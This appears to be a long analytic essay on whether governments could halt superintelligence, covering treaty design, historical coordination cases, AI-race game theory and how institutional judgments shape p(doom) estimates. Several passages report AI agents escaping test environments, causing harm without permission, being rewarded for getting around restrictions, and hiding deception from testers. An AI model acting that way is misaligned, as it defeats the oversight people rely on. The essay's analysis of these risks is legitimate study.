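A better reply draws on *Inadequate Equilibria*, which defines inadequacy relative to a particular task. Nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, but governments have for generations had the inspectors, export controls and police needed to stop one from being built. The pandemic gives this some support, since governments shut down economies within weeks even as they misunderstood how the virus spread. Someone can therefore consistently think that officials are bad at most things but are still more likely to stop AI companies than the companies are to solve alignment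 in time.

But both powers would have to see the threat the same way. Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, complains that almost nobody in political science has asked how a danger to the whole species affects relations between great powers. He names as an exception Nathan Sears, who argued in his doctoral thesis that states have often failed to treat such dangers as a common enemy because great powers put their own national security first. China's reaction in September 2026 could fit either rivalry or a shared sense of threat. Its state security minister wrote that American AI threatened Chinese infrastructure, treating the United States as a rival. Its internet regulator also warned about frontier models escaping their test environments, a worry Americans share.

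Deciding when to lift the treaty's restrictions may be the hardest task it gives institutions. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them once alignment researchers have had years of success and experts agree that their methods work. Someone would have to tell a real solution from a false one while companies and governments pressed for permission to resume development. In 2022, Soares listed this skill among the things he expected AI developers to lack.

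### Secret projects and broken treaties

A signed treaty could make matters worse if careful countries stopped and one government continued in secret, because the first superintelligence might then come from a hidden project with no outside scrutiny. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might have to choose between tolerating that risk and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves. They would also let existing chips keep running, so a country that openly broke the treaty might need little time to catch up. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could lengthen that time to a decade or more, but the researchers thought the drawbacks were too great.

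In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, Manheim (2026) argues that any such treaty will be unstable because a country that cheats could gain so much. He proposes that governments publicly agree in advance that the punishment for cheating will outweigh the gain. As with the companies, the temptation to cheat is much weaker for leaders who expect the race to kill them too. Persuading both governments that the danger is real would therefore reduce the need for inspectors, but not remove it, since one overconfident leader could be enough to wreck the treaty.

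Critics also fear the power the treaty would give governments. The council would initially have two members, one of them a one-party state. It would decide what computer scientists everywhere may study, and its agents would keep track of people with the relevant skills. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse this power. They propose narrow legal powers, openness and joint control, and point out that the United States already conducts surveillance and restricts nuclear research. They also argue that the present course is worse, because an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made.

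That last comparison is fair for readers who expect alignment to succeed. It is less persuasive to anyone who shares MIRI's main fear, that nobody would be in control. They see a choice between a real risk of oppression and a much larger risk of extinction, and the case for the treaty again depends on how likely one thinks extinction is.

Some people worry that a halt would never end. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this fear strange and compares it to that of a person on fire who refuses water in case he can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters think, later generations will not forget about it. Few bans on useful technologies have lasted, which mostly supports her view. This record is less reassuring for people who think alignment may take a very long time, since a halt might end too soon.

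### What a small chance is worth

Supporters of the treaty can accept most of these doubts and still think the campaign worthwhile. If it raised the chance of an effective treaty from 2 to 3 percent, and such a treaty would cut the risk of extinction from 95 to 25 percent, the campaign would save on average about 57 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, though it would almost certainly fail. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Scott Alexander also supports advocacy for a global pause, but objects to campaigns devoted mainly to getting companies to stop on their own.

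The calculation must also include the chance of a bad treaty. If someone puts the risk of doom at 95 percent, a botched agreement can add at most five percentage points, while a good one could remove most of the risk. If someone puts it at 10 percent, a good treaty can remove at most ten points, and a botched one that hands the lead to a reckless secret project could add far more than that. Pessimists and moderates can therefore agree about every weakness in the draft and still disagree about whether to support it.

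Scher and colleagues say that even a 10 percent chance of extinction justifies the agreement. Readers who hold that estimate need more assurance that the agreement would not backfire than readers who expect extinction without it. The draft's staged version should be easier for the first group to accept. Governments would begin with measures to share information and build trust, add restrictions as political support grew, and test whether inspections worked before relying on them to stop a secret project.

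## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The chance that governments could agree to halt superintelligence depends partly on how closely that task resembles ones they have already managed or failed at. The table compares seven cases. The entries are rough judgments, and some cases overlap.

| Case | Clear beforehand? | Speed of feedback | Visible harm? | Cost of acting | Who had to agree | Substitute or remedy | Could failure be corrected? |
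|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 response | Yes, except for the timing | Weeks | Yes, once hospitals filled | Enormous | Each government separately | Vaccines after eleven months | Partly, after many deaths |
| Preventing the next pandemic | Yes | Years to decades | Not between outbreaks | Low | One government for a funding ban, most for a treaty | Safer research, DNA screening | Yes, after another pandemic |
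| Ozone | In theory, from 1974 | Years | Ozone hole from 1985 | Low | A few producer countries, then all | Yes, by the early 1990s | Yes, over decades |
| Smallpox | Yes | Weeks | Yes | Low | Every affected country | Vaccine since 1796 | Yes, by trying again |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Yes | Years | Tests yes, secret programmes no | Low for most, high for threatened states | Every country able to build a bomb | Protection by an ally | Sometimes, unless war came first |
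| AI developers' precautions | Disputed | Days to months | Little so far | Lost time, perhaps a lost lead | One company, under pressure from rivals | Monitoring, partly | Yes, so far |
| Government rules for frontier AI | Disputed | Months to years | Little so far | Moderate for testing, very high for a halt | One government for testing, at least two for a halt | Existing and narrower AI, partly | Yes, so far |

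The number of parties that had to cooperate doesn't reliably predict whether a response succeeded. Smallpox eradication succeeded even though it needed every affected country to cooperate, while OpenAI didn't stop its tests in June 2026, which it could have done on its own. Visible harm doesn't guarantee a good response either, as the pandemic showed.

In the clearest successes, people already knew how to make a remedy, or soon would. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* similarly argues that, for ozone, substitutes for CFCs were available, the danger of skin cancer was easy to explain, and the benefits exceeded the costs for most countries. But there are many ways to sort seven cases by seven features, so some pattern would probably appear by chance.

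### One competence or many

If a single general competence determined how well institutions perform, an institution that handled one danger well should usually handle others well too. But the WHO gave up on eradicating malaria while its smallpox campaign was on the way to success. The two campaigns shared a parent organisation and many member governments, and the diseases differed far more than the institutions did.

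Treaties allow a similar comparison. *Environmental cooperation* (Sandler, 2017) contrasts the Montreal Protocol with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that both treaties cover gases that stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, and that no country can solve either problem alone. Largely the same governments negotiated the two treaties ten years apart, yet Montreal worked and Kyoto barely did.

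These cases don't show a clear decline in institutional competence, though they are too few to rule one out. A pessimist could point out that the ozone and smallpox successes are decades old, whereas the United States has recently left the WHO and let its last nuclear treaty with Russia expire. But the malaria campaign and the ban on biological weapons also failed decades ago, and the COVID-19 vaccines succeeded in 2020.

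All this counts against the strong version of shared competence, in which a government bad at one thing is bad at nearly everything. It is consistent with a weaker version, in which some countries are somewhat better than others at most things.

### Did preparedness rankings predict deaths?

COVID-19 tested that weaker version soon after experts had quantified it. The 2019 Global Health Security Index scored countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and on their health systems and general vulnerability.

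Among the first results, Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found no correlation between preparedness scores and either detection response time or deaths. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* reports that most published tests reached similar conclusions, and that several found countries with higher scores had done worse.

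The index's scores matched later data better. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared them with COVID-19 death rates in the major EU countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic the correlation was +0.52, so countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, the direction the index's designers would have expected. At that point the scores accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in death rates. Part of the reversal may be due to timing, since the virus reached some well-connected rich countries first.

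*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) instead used excess deaths, measured against the 2015–2019 trend in each of 59 countries. In 2020 and 2021, countries with higher scores had significantly fewer excess deaths.

But much of that relationship came from the difference between richer and poorer countries. Advanced economies scored 58 out of 100 on average, compared with 47 for emerging economies, and had fewer excess deaths. Within each group, the link was no longer statistically significant in most years. Splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a real effect harder to detect, and Jang and colleagues used the 2021 edition of the index, which came out during the pandemic. Even so, a rich country's score was a poor guide to how it would do compared with other rich countries.

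A general capacity does seem to come with wealth and stable institutions. But the governments that matter most for frontier AI already have a great deal of it, so it is little help in predicting whether they will handle AI well.

### When treaties succeed

In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008), the economist Scott Barrett argues that a climate treaty must require large cuts in emissions and still get countries to join and comply. Meeting one or two of these conditions is easy. Nearly every country joined the 1992 climate convention and complied perfectly, because it did not require anyone to cut emissions.

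Kyoto failed on all three. The United States stayed out, developing countries joined because they had no cuts to make, and Canada's emissions in 2005 were about 30 percent above its target. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, Kyoto did not ban trade with countries that had not joined.

Barrett takes his example of enforcement that works from trade. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled that they broke its rules. The European Union was then entitled to retaliate, and it threatened tariffs on products from politically sensitive states, including Florida's citrus fruit. The threat was credible because the EU would have gained by carrying it out. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to begin.

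Such threats are rare between countries. In *The Paris Agreement* (2016), Barrett calls the international system "very bad at enforcement" but "very good at coordination". Coordination is easier because each country wants to do its part as long as the others do theirs. He advises looking for agreements that turn enforcement problems into coordination problems.

A terrible enough danger can sometimes make countries keep an agreement without any other enforcement. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, considers a case where countries know exactly how much pollution would trigger a catastrophe. If they have agreed to stop just short of that point, any country that cheats brings the catastrophe on itself, so "nature herself enforces an agreement". If they don't know where the threshold is, a little cheating raises the risk only slightly, so each country is tempted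 to cheat. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be doesn't have this effect.

Experiments support the idea. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, put 240 people into groups of six and gave each person $40. In each of ten rounds, players could pay $0, $2 or $4 into a common fund. If the fund ended below a threshold, everyone in the group lost 90 percent of their remaining money. Some groups knew the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the groups that didn't know the threshold received a surprise warning that narrowed the range. The table shows how many groups in each condition paid in at least $120.

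| What players knew about the threshold | Groups reaching $120 |
|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | 9 of 10 |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 3 of 10 |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | 4 of 10 |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | 7 of 10 |

The vague warning hardly helped. The precise one appeared to help a lot, although with only ten groups in each condition, the difference between three and seven could be chance. Even after the precise warning, only two groups paid the $132 ($22 per player) needed to be completely safe. In an earlier experiment by Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, every group failed when the threshold could be anywhere from 140 to 160, but 40 percent succeeded when the range was 145 to 155.

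The result suggests that a warning shot needs to show people how much more capable AI agents would have to become before people could no longer control them, although governments may not behave like students playing for $40. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that AI agents can do serious harm without permission, but not how far they were from that point, so it was closer to the vague warning than to the precise one.

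### Where AI fits

Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) sorts shared problems by whose effort matters. Some need only a single best effort, which one country or a small group can supply. Others depend on the weakest link, the country that does the least. Some depend on everyone's combined effort, and some on mutual restraint, where states agree on what not to do.

AI belongs in several of these categories. A reliable alignment method would be close to a single best effort, since one laboratory could discover it for everyone, though other developers would still have to use it. This part of the problem needs the least cooperation, but nobody knows how to solve it. A permanent halt needs the most cooperation, because it requires mutual restraint and depends on the weakest link, so one secret project could defeat it. Governments do know much more about how to carry out a halt than anyone knows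 about how to make alignment reliable.

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, concludes that governing transformative AI is harder than any of the historical problems it is compared with. Dasdan's five conditions for a coordination trap amount to a prisoner's dilemma among independent parties in which nobody can enforce an agreement.

Dasdan rates each condition on a scale that rises in powers of ten and combines the ratings into an index. AI scores 3,981, while climate change and nuclear rivalry score 1,000 each. Dasdan calls this gap "orders of magnitude", but AI's score is about four times the others. Dasdan also acknowledges that the scale is somewhat arbitrary. If inspectors could track AI chips well enough to lower the enforcement rating by one step, AI's index would fall to about 2,500.

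The conclusion depends mainly on two assumptions, that racing is always advantageous and that nobody can verify an agreement. Dasdan's own proof shows that the trap disappears if either assumption is false. Two models from 2026 suggest that the first may be false.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that each choose how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. Whenever the leading company's AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both companies' profits. If the risk is low, the companies race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the companies can keep pace with safety research without any government requiring it. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last, so expectations matter.

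Suppose both companies' profits would grow 5 percentage points a year faster if they raced together than if they paced together. Both would then do better by pacing if racing carried a steady disaster risk of more than about 5 percent a year. Each may still be tempted to pull ahead, especially if it can hide its progress for a while. This is a serious problem because developers keep their best models secret.

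The companies in this model care only about profit, so executives who also want to stay alive should hold back sooner. But the model assumes both companies know how large the risk is and exactly where safety stands. Real developers know neither, and in the threshold experiments that kind of ignorance destroyed cooperation.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two rational states and assumes that racing to superintelligence carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. In a simplified version of the argument, two evenly matched states value a safe victory at 1, a defeat at 0 and a catastrophe at −*C*. If both pause to work on safety, each has an even chance of winning later, which is worth 0.5. A state that races alone is sure to arrive first, so its expected value is 0.85 − 0.15*C*. Racing alone is therefore worse than pausing together if a catastrophe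 is more than about 2.3 times as bad as victory is good.

A state that expects its rival to race does better by racing too, since pausing would let the rival win. Both states would prefer a joint pause, but each needs to trust that the other will keep to it. Roussel and colleagues also find cases in which a frightened leader pauses but a weaker rival keeps racing because it sees a chance to win.

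The 15 percent figure matters a great deal, because at the 95 percent risk that some pessimists expect, racing alone is worth less than a joint pause even if the state considers catastrophe no worse than defeat. But leaders act on their own estimate of the risk, which for most of them is probably much lower.

### Sleepwalk bias

Forecasters may not allow enough for how people's beliefs about a danger can change as it approaches. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, Stefan Schubert (2016) coined the term *sleepwalk bias* for the tendency to underestimate how much people will do to avoid a disaster. His examples include Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would do nothing to avert revolution, predictions that resources would run out, and the Year 2000 computer bug.

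He suggests two causes: extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it, and people confuse predictions with warnings about what will happen if nobody acts. Kennedy's nuclear forecast was partly such a warning.

Commenters on the post gave examples of disasters that people did sleepwalk into. Diplomats had more than a month to prevent the First World War, and financial authorities failed to prevent the crisis of 2008. Schubert replied that he claimed only that people expect sleepwalking more often than it happens.

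Schubert also listed conditions that make a failure to prevent disaster more likely. The disaster may arrive too fast, or people may not be able to tell whether it is coming. Voters may have more immediate worries. Conflict or free-riding may get in the way, or the problem may prove technically harder than it looked. Superintelligence could plausibly meet all of these conditions, and Schubert named AGI as a possible example of an unclear danger.

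The events of 2026 partly support him. Few people in 2022 would have predicted that more than a thousand employees of AI companies would ask for a way to slow AI down, or that members of both parties in Congress would propose letting officials block new models. But a surprisingly large reaction can still come too late, as happened in the pandemic.

Pessimists argue that ordinary institutional performance is enough to produce a disaster if people get one attempt at aligning a superintelligence and little time to prepare. Bensinger writes in *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment* that his case for a high p(doom) needs only "quite weak claims about humanity/society".

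The older successes all involved repeated attempts. Governments strengthened the Montreal Protocol several times, and the smallpox campaign changed its strategy after years of slow progress. An institution with an independent 30 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. Its historical record could therefore look impressive even though it would probably fail if it had only one attempt.

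The argument is strongest for the moment when someone first relies on a superintelligence being aligned. Many earlier failures can be corrected. Companies can fix their monitoring after an accident, and Congress can pass a bill next year that failed this year. How many more attempts they get depends on how quickly AI improves.

### Who chose the cases

Pessimists chose the pandemic cases, and optimists chose most of the older ones. *Pessimism and Optimism in the Debate on Climate Change* describes the same habit among climate pessimists, who point to a long history of failed agreements.

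Neither list is a representative sample, so neither shows how often institutions succeed. An optimist could fill a book with successes, and a pessimist could fill one with failures, whether institutions had handled 30 or 70 of 100 comparable dangers well.

Climate change is the most obvious omission from the seven cases. In 1988 a conference in Toronto called for a 20 percent cut in global carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. Barrett reports that emissions had risen 32 percent by 2004. Including climate change would make the record look worse, but it would fit the pattern in the table, because cutting emissions was expensive and substitutes for fossil fuels were poor at the time.

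One commenter on Schubert's post proposed gathering a representative sample of warnings and seeing how each turned out. A researcher could take every danger that a particular scientific body warned about in a particular decade, including those since forgotten. The hard part would be telling successes from false alarms, because when a predicted disaster does not happen, people may have prevented it or the danger may never have been real. Experts still argue about how much harm the Year 2000 bug would have done if nobody had fixed it.

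The researcher would also have to decide when to judge the result, because the verdicts on Omegaven, gain-of-function research and New START all depend on the year. The remedy for ozone depletion took decades and still came in time, but a remedy for AI has to be in place before somebody can build a superintelligence, and nobody knows when that will be.

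## How much of a high estimate rests on institutions

Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect disaster, he writes that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that turned out to work.

Yudkowsky's analogy for such a simple idea comes from the history of neural networks. Each artificial neuron passes its input through a formula, and for decades most networks used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve whose slope is never more than one quarter. Training sends a correction signal back through the network, and every layer multiplies it by that slope, so ten layers can shrink it to less than a millionth. ReLU, which replaced the sigmoid, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. It is simpler and works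 much better, but researchers took decades to find and adopt it. Yudkowsky expects people to try to build superintelligence with the equivalent of sigmoids, before they have found the simple ideas that work better.

If he is right, how hard alignment is depends partly on how many years people have, how many attempts they get and how much care they take. A method that needs 30 years of patient work can't be finished in time if companies build a superintelligence in five, but it can be if governments make them wait 40. Anyone who says alignment is too hard is therefore also predicting how institutions will behave.

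Good institutions could remove only one of the two obstacles Yudkowsky describes, and he thinks either alone would threaten humanity. A well-enforced halt would remove the time limit, which exists because he expects five other developers to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. People would still have to succeed on the first critical try, since a failure would leave nobody to try again.

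Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that there is only one critical try but expects researchers to learn a great deal from experiments before it. He worries that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it. He thinks this makes "the institutional problem vastly harder" and the scientific one only a little harder. Yudkowsky expects many of the worst problems to appear first in systems too dangerous to experiment on. The more of these problems there are, the less extra time would help even good institutions.

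### Two premises in one number

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10 percent chance alignment is easy, meaning even careless companies would get it right. If it is hard, humanity survives only with competent institutions, which have a 5 percent chance of existing and, if they exist, a 70 percent chance of succeeding. The chance of survival is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.7, or about 13 percent, so p(doom) is 87 percent. The table shows how changing either assumption affects p(doom).

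| | Institutions 5% likely to be competent | Institutions certainly competent |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment 10% likely to be easy | 87% | 27% |
| Alignment 50% likely to be easy | 48% | 15% |

Making institutions certainly competent lowers p(doom) by 60 percentage points, and raising the chance that alignment is easy lowers it by 39. These reductions add up to 99 points, more than the original estimate of 87, so they cannot be each premise's share of it. If the chance that alignment is easy is raised first, making institutions competent lowers p(doom) by only 33 more points, because competent institutions are less likely to be needed. Since the effect of each premise depends on the other, no single percentage of the estimate can be attributed to institutions.

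In the example, someone who accepts the 70 percent success rate needs to be very pessimistic about both alignment and institutions to reach a near-certain estimate. If there is a 10 percent chance that alignment is easy, p(doom) cannot exceed 90 percent, even if institutions are sure to fail. If alignment is certainly hard, p(doom) is above 90 percent only when the chance of competent institutions is below about 14 percent.

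Someone who thinks even competent institutions would probably fail can hold a high estimate without assuming that institutions are inadequate. If alignment has a 2 percent chance of being easy, and competent institutions would succeed only 5 percent of the time when it isn't, p(doom) is 93 percent even if institutions are certain to be competent.

### Estimates for different amounts of effort

Some forecasters estimate the risk separately for different levels of effort, which tells readers more than a single p(doom). Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, did this in 2025 in "Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk". His Plan A is a strong international agreement that slows AI down. Plan D is roughly today's world, where perhaps ten people in each company are trying to implement safety measures. He put the chance of an AI takeover at about 7 percent under Plan A and 45 percent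 under Plan D, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of a think tank that briefs policymakers on AI risk.

In July 2026 Greenblatt and five co-authors published AI 2040, a scenario from the nonprofit AI Futures Project that recommends a version of Plan A. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) collects their estimates. The table gives three authors' estimates of the chance that misaligned AI takes over if governments or companies attempt each plan from 2029.

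| Author | Plan D: race, with little spent on safety | Plan C: the leading company spends part of its lead on safety | Plan A: verified international slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 90% | About 70% | 30% at most |
| Eli Lifland | 75% | 50–60% | 28% |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 45% | About 20% | 19% |

By Kokotajlo's figures, at least two-thirds of the risk in a race would disappear if governments seriously attempted Plan A. The three authors disagree mostly about humanity's chances of surviving if it handles AI carelessly, and much less about its chances if it is careful.

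They also disagree about how much a partial effort would help. Judging by Greenblatt's figures, a modest effort by one company would bring most of the benefit, while Kokotajlo thinks humanity would still be more likely than not to lose control. The figures for Plan C come from a different part of the project, so small differences between columns mean little.

Lifland expects effort to matter so much because the plans differ greatly in how much time and safety research they allow. Under Plan D, he expects about a year between AI that can automate programming and AI that could take over, with about 200 researcher-years spent on safety in that time. Under Plan A, he expects six years and a million researcher-years. In Yudkowsky's terms, Plan A would give researchers a much better chance of writing some of the missing textbook.

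Governments may never attempt Plan A. The five authors who gave estimates put its chance of happening at only 3 to 15 percent, and all of them consider Plan D the most likely course. They also think an agreement, once made, would have about a 50 percent chance of collapsing or seriously weakening by 2040. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that even "a nimble and competent government" would struggle if superintelligence arrived over a year or two. That had brought him close to despair, so he values the agreement mainly for the extra time it would provide.

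### Who would change their mind about good institutions

Some people would remain pessimistic even if governments carried out Plan A. MIRI expected everyone to die even if a single, tightly controlled project built superintelligence. Mitchell Porter, commenting on Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, argues that millions of AIs as clever as the best human experts would escape control despite any amount of regulation and transparency. Better institutions would reassure these pessimists only by stopping anyone from building such systems.

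Mowshowitz agrees with another critic that Plan A makes sense only if alignment is hard enough to need it and easy enough to finish before the agreement breaks down. *Different senses of alignment by default* calls a similar view "tractable alignment", meaning that business as usual would end badly but a feasible amount of research, regulation and care could prevent catastrophe. Institutions matter most to the estimates of people who hold this view, and much less to those of people who think alignment is easy or that nobody could achieve it in any amount of time governments could plausibly gain.

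In *Success without dignity* (2023), Holden Karnofsky thought humanity had a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even with very poor institutions. He put that chance at more than 10 percent even if the field of AI safety gained no more influence and made no surprising discoveries. He thought that if AI of roughly human ability proved easy to align, large numbers of aligned systems could help restrain the others. He compared society's precautions to a bed net with gaping holes, which may still prevent malaria.

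Karnofsky was only mildly optimistic. A chance of survival above 10 percent contradicts near-certain doom, but it doesn't make survival likely. He answered three main objections by saying that each was less than 50 percent likely to be right. But if each had a 40 percent chance of being right and they were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be only about 22 percent.

Christiano, like Yudkowsky, has a low opinion of institutions. In 2019 he gave humanity even odds of rising to a challenge like the one AI poses, and COVID-19 made him less confident. He also called not building powerful AI a difficult policy problem, and said governments had often failed at similar problems even when they had less to gain by cheating. But he thought people did not yet know how hard alignment was, and that much of humanity's chance of survival came from the possibility that it was easier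 than he feared. He therefore disagreed with Yudkowsky mostly on technical questions, but also partly on politics, because he thought a ban on dangerous AI was more likely than Yudkowsky thought survival was by any means.

In 2023 Christiano estimated a 22 percent chance of an AI takeover and a 46 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. More than half of the second figure comes from outcomes other than takeover, so he would have been worried even if AI could be controlled.

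Christiano may now expect a faster takeoff than he once did. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026) reported a recent conversation in which he gave only a 40 percent chance to a slow takeoff, meaning that the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. A faster takeoff would be harder for any government to handle, even a competent one.

A person's opinions about alignment and institutions can also move in opposite directions. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, once thought solving misalignment would take brilliant new insights. He now thinks developers could deal with much of the problem by taking about 40 known measures, none especially hard. But he has become far more doubtful that companies will have the time or willingness to take them. The essay on political will quotes him to argue that research is no longer the main obstacle, though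 its author admits having a stake in that conclusion.

The nonprofit SaferAI's ratings of AI companies give a rough idea of how much the companies could improve without new research. Anthropic has the highest score, 35 percent, and a company that copied the best practice of every developer would score 59 percent. Closing that 24-point gap would depend mainly on will and money, since at least one company already follows each of the practices involved. Scoring above 59 percent would require precautions that no developer takes, perhaps including some that nobody yet knows how to take.

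### Institutions in low estimates

Optimists also rely on a view of institutions, though they may not notice until they lose confidence in it. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, by someone who works for an AI safety organisation, describes a former p(doom) of 5 to 15 percent. One major reason for that estimate was the writer's belief that politicians and the public would crush the AI companies once the danger became real. The writer admits that the figure mostly reflected mood.

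The writer revised their view after the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI seemed more reckless than they had thought possible and its models seemed less aligned. The writer still expected society to react, and thought the accident might prompt it to. But laws and coalitions take years, and the writer now thought humanity might have only six months to two years, so the institutional part of the revision was mostly about time. The writer gave no new figure, but called serious loss of control the default without a strong response, and still thought such a response more likely than not.

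In the table of invented numbers, someone who trusts institutions completely and thinks alignment has a 50 percent chance of being easy has a p(doom) of 15 percent, the top of the writer's old range. If that person decided that institutions had only a 5 percent chance of being competent, their p(doom) would rise to 48 percent, even if their view of alignment stayed the same. To stay at 15 percent, they would then have to raise their estimate of the chance that alignment is easy to about 84 percent.

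*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026) gives more of the reasoning behind a moderate estimate. In 2025 Robins worked through 11 claims that would each undermine the case for doom, for example that AGI is far off or that people will solve alignment. His answers implied a p(doom) of 37.5 percent. He thought that was far too high and cut it to 3.38 percent, partly because AI developers and senior officials, who had the best information, seemed to think everything would be fine.

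A year later he called that reasoning "incredibly politically naive". Developers might see the danger and race anyway, and officials might have missed it or been afraid to mention it, so he stopped lowering his estimate because of how either group behaved. His 2025 figure was low partly because he trusted that the people in charge knew what they were doing, though it had looked like the estimate of someone sceptical about AI risk.

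The same year's events made him more hopeful about institutions in another respect. His list includes the chance that people would spot a misaligned AGI and stop it from taking over. He raised this from 20 to 30 percent because recent accidents had shown that some dangers appear gradually and because companies and governments were paying attention. He wrote that events had disproved the fear of a sudden jump in danger. That is too strong, because small accidents now do not rule out a jump later.

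The list now gave Robins 42 percent. He averaged that with the estimate of a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 0.88 percent. He gave their figure 60 percent of the weight, which produced 17.42 percent. The 80 percent weight he had used a year before would have produced 9 percent. His choice of how much to trust each source therefore matters much more than the decimal places, and he calls the 60 percent largely arbitrary.

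### Working through one revision

The earlier three-problem model shows how a pessimist should respond to good news about institutions. Suppose humanity must solve all three problems and there is a 10 percent chance that its institutions are competent, so p(doom) is 92 percent. Then Congress passes a strict AI law. The pessimist thinks competent institutions would have done this 60 percent of the time and incompetent ones 20 percent of the time, so the law is three times as likely with competent institutions.

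Before the law passed, the odds of competence were 1 to 9. Multiplying by three makes them 3 to 9, a probability of 25 percent. The chance of survival rises from 8 to 19 percent, so p(doom) falls from 92 to 81 percent. The pessimist should still expect doom but should no longer call it near-certain.

A second, independent piece of evidence just as strong would raise the chance of competence to 50 percent and lower p(doom) to 63 percent. A third would lower p(doom) to 45 percent. Bad news has a smaller effect because the pessimist already expected incompetence. If the first piece of evidence had instead been three times as likely under incompetence as under competence, p(doom) would have risen only from 92 to 97 percent.

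If solving any one of the three problems were enough to prevent doom, the same law would lower p(doom) from 46 to 38 percent. If the pessimist thought even competent institutions had little chance of aligning a superintelligence, the law would barely lower the estimate unless it could help stop people from building one.

### What should change the estimate

The table lists events that should change p(doom) and who expected them. In the rows about institutions, an event is weak evidence if it is less than twice as likely under one view of institutions as under the other, moderate if it is two to four times as likely, and strong if it is more than four times as likely. The alignment row uses the same scale for whether alignment is achievable. These ratings are rough judgments.

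| Observation | Seen by early December 2026? | Effect on p(doom) | Expected beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company drops a costly safety promise because of competition | Yes, Anthropic in February | Raises it weakly | Yudkowsky's 2022 account of the race implied it |
| Staff see a warning sign and the work continues | Yes, OpenAI in June | Raises it moderately | Soares's 2022 list included this danger |
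| A company cancels a model after its own safety tests | Yes, OpenAI in September | Lowers it weakly | No; in Yudkowsky's 2022 story the managers carry on |
| Serious bills follow an accident within months | Yes | Lowers it weakly | Only in general terms, by Schubert |
| Companies ignore the White House's safety deadlines and pay no price | Not yet due | Would raise it weakly | Critics noted that the pledges carried no penalty |
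| Officials use a new law to stop a company from using a dangerous model internally | No | Would lower it moderately | Soares expected governments to respond badly |
| The United States and China verify limits on each other's AI training | No | Would lower it strongly | AI 2040's authors gave their version 3 to 15 percent |
| An alignment method still works on much stronger models when outsiders try to break it | No | Would lower it strongly | Christiano expected research to help more than Yudkowsky did |

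Several observations can come from one event. The break-in at Hugging Face added force to the employees' letter, some of the bills and the companies' September pledge. Counting each as separate evidence of competence would make someone hopeful too quickly. Similarly, several broken promises made under the same commercial pressure are not independent signs of incompetence.

Good behaviour by today's models does not belong in the table, because both sides expected it. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned" but still treats the problem as unsolved. In Yudkowsky's story about DeepMind, the signs of deception disappear before the disaster. A model's good behaviour is much better evidence when researchers can explain it and can show that the model did not realise they were testing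 it.

In 2023 Karnofsky found the leading models relatively reassuring because developers trained them with very little reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for fooling its supervisors. He guessed that the situation would get worse. By 2026 reinforcement learning was a major part of OpenAI's work, and the company found that this training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions. This technical evidence should lower the chance that alignment is easy, and Karnofsky foresaw it without being nearly certain of doom.

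Christiano expected AI systems to show milder forms of dangerous abilities before the full ones, and the July break-in fits that expectation. But it hardly contradicts Yudkowsky, who agrees that people can learn something from weaker systems and denies only that those systems will reveal every lethal problem in time. In 2022 Christiano complained that many of Yudkowsky's predictions concern events so late that nobody can check his record, and offered to make competing predictions on any questions Yudkowsky chose.

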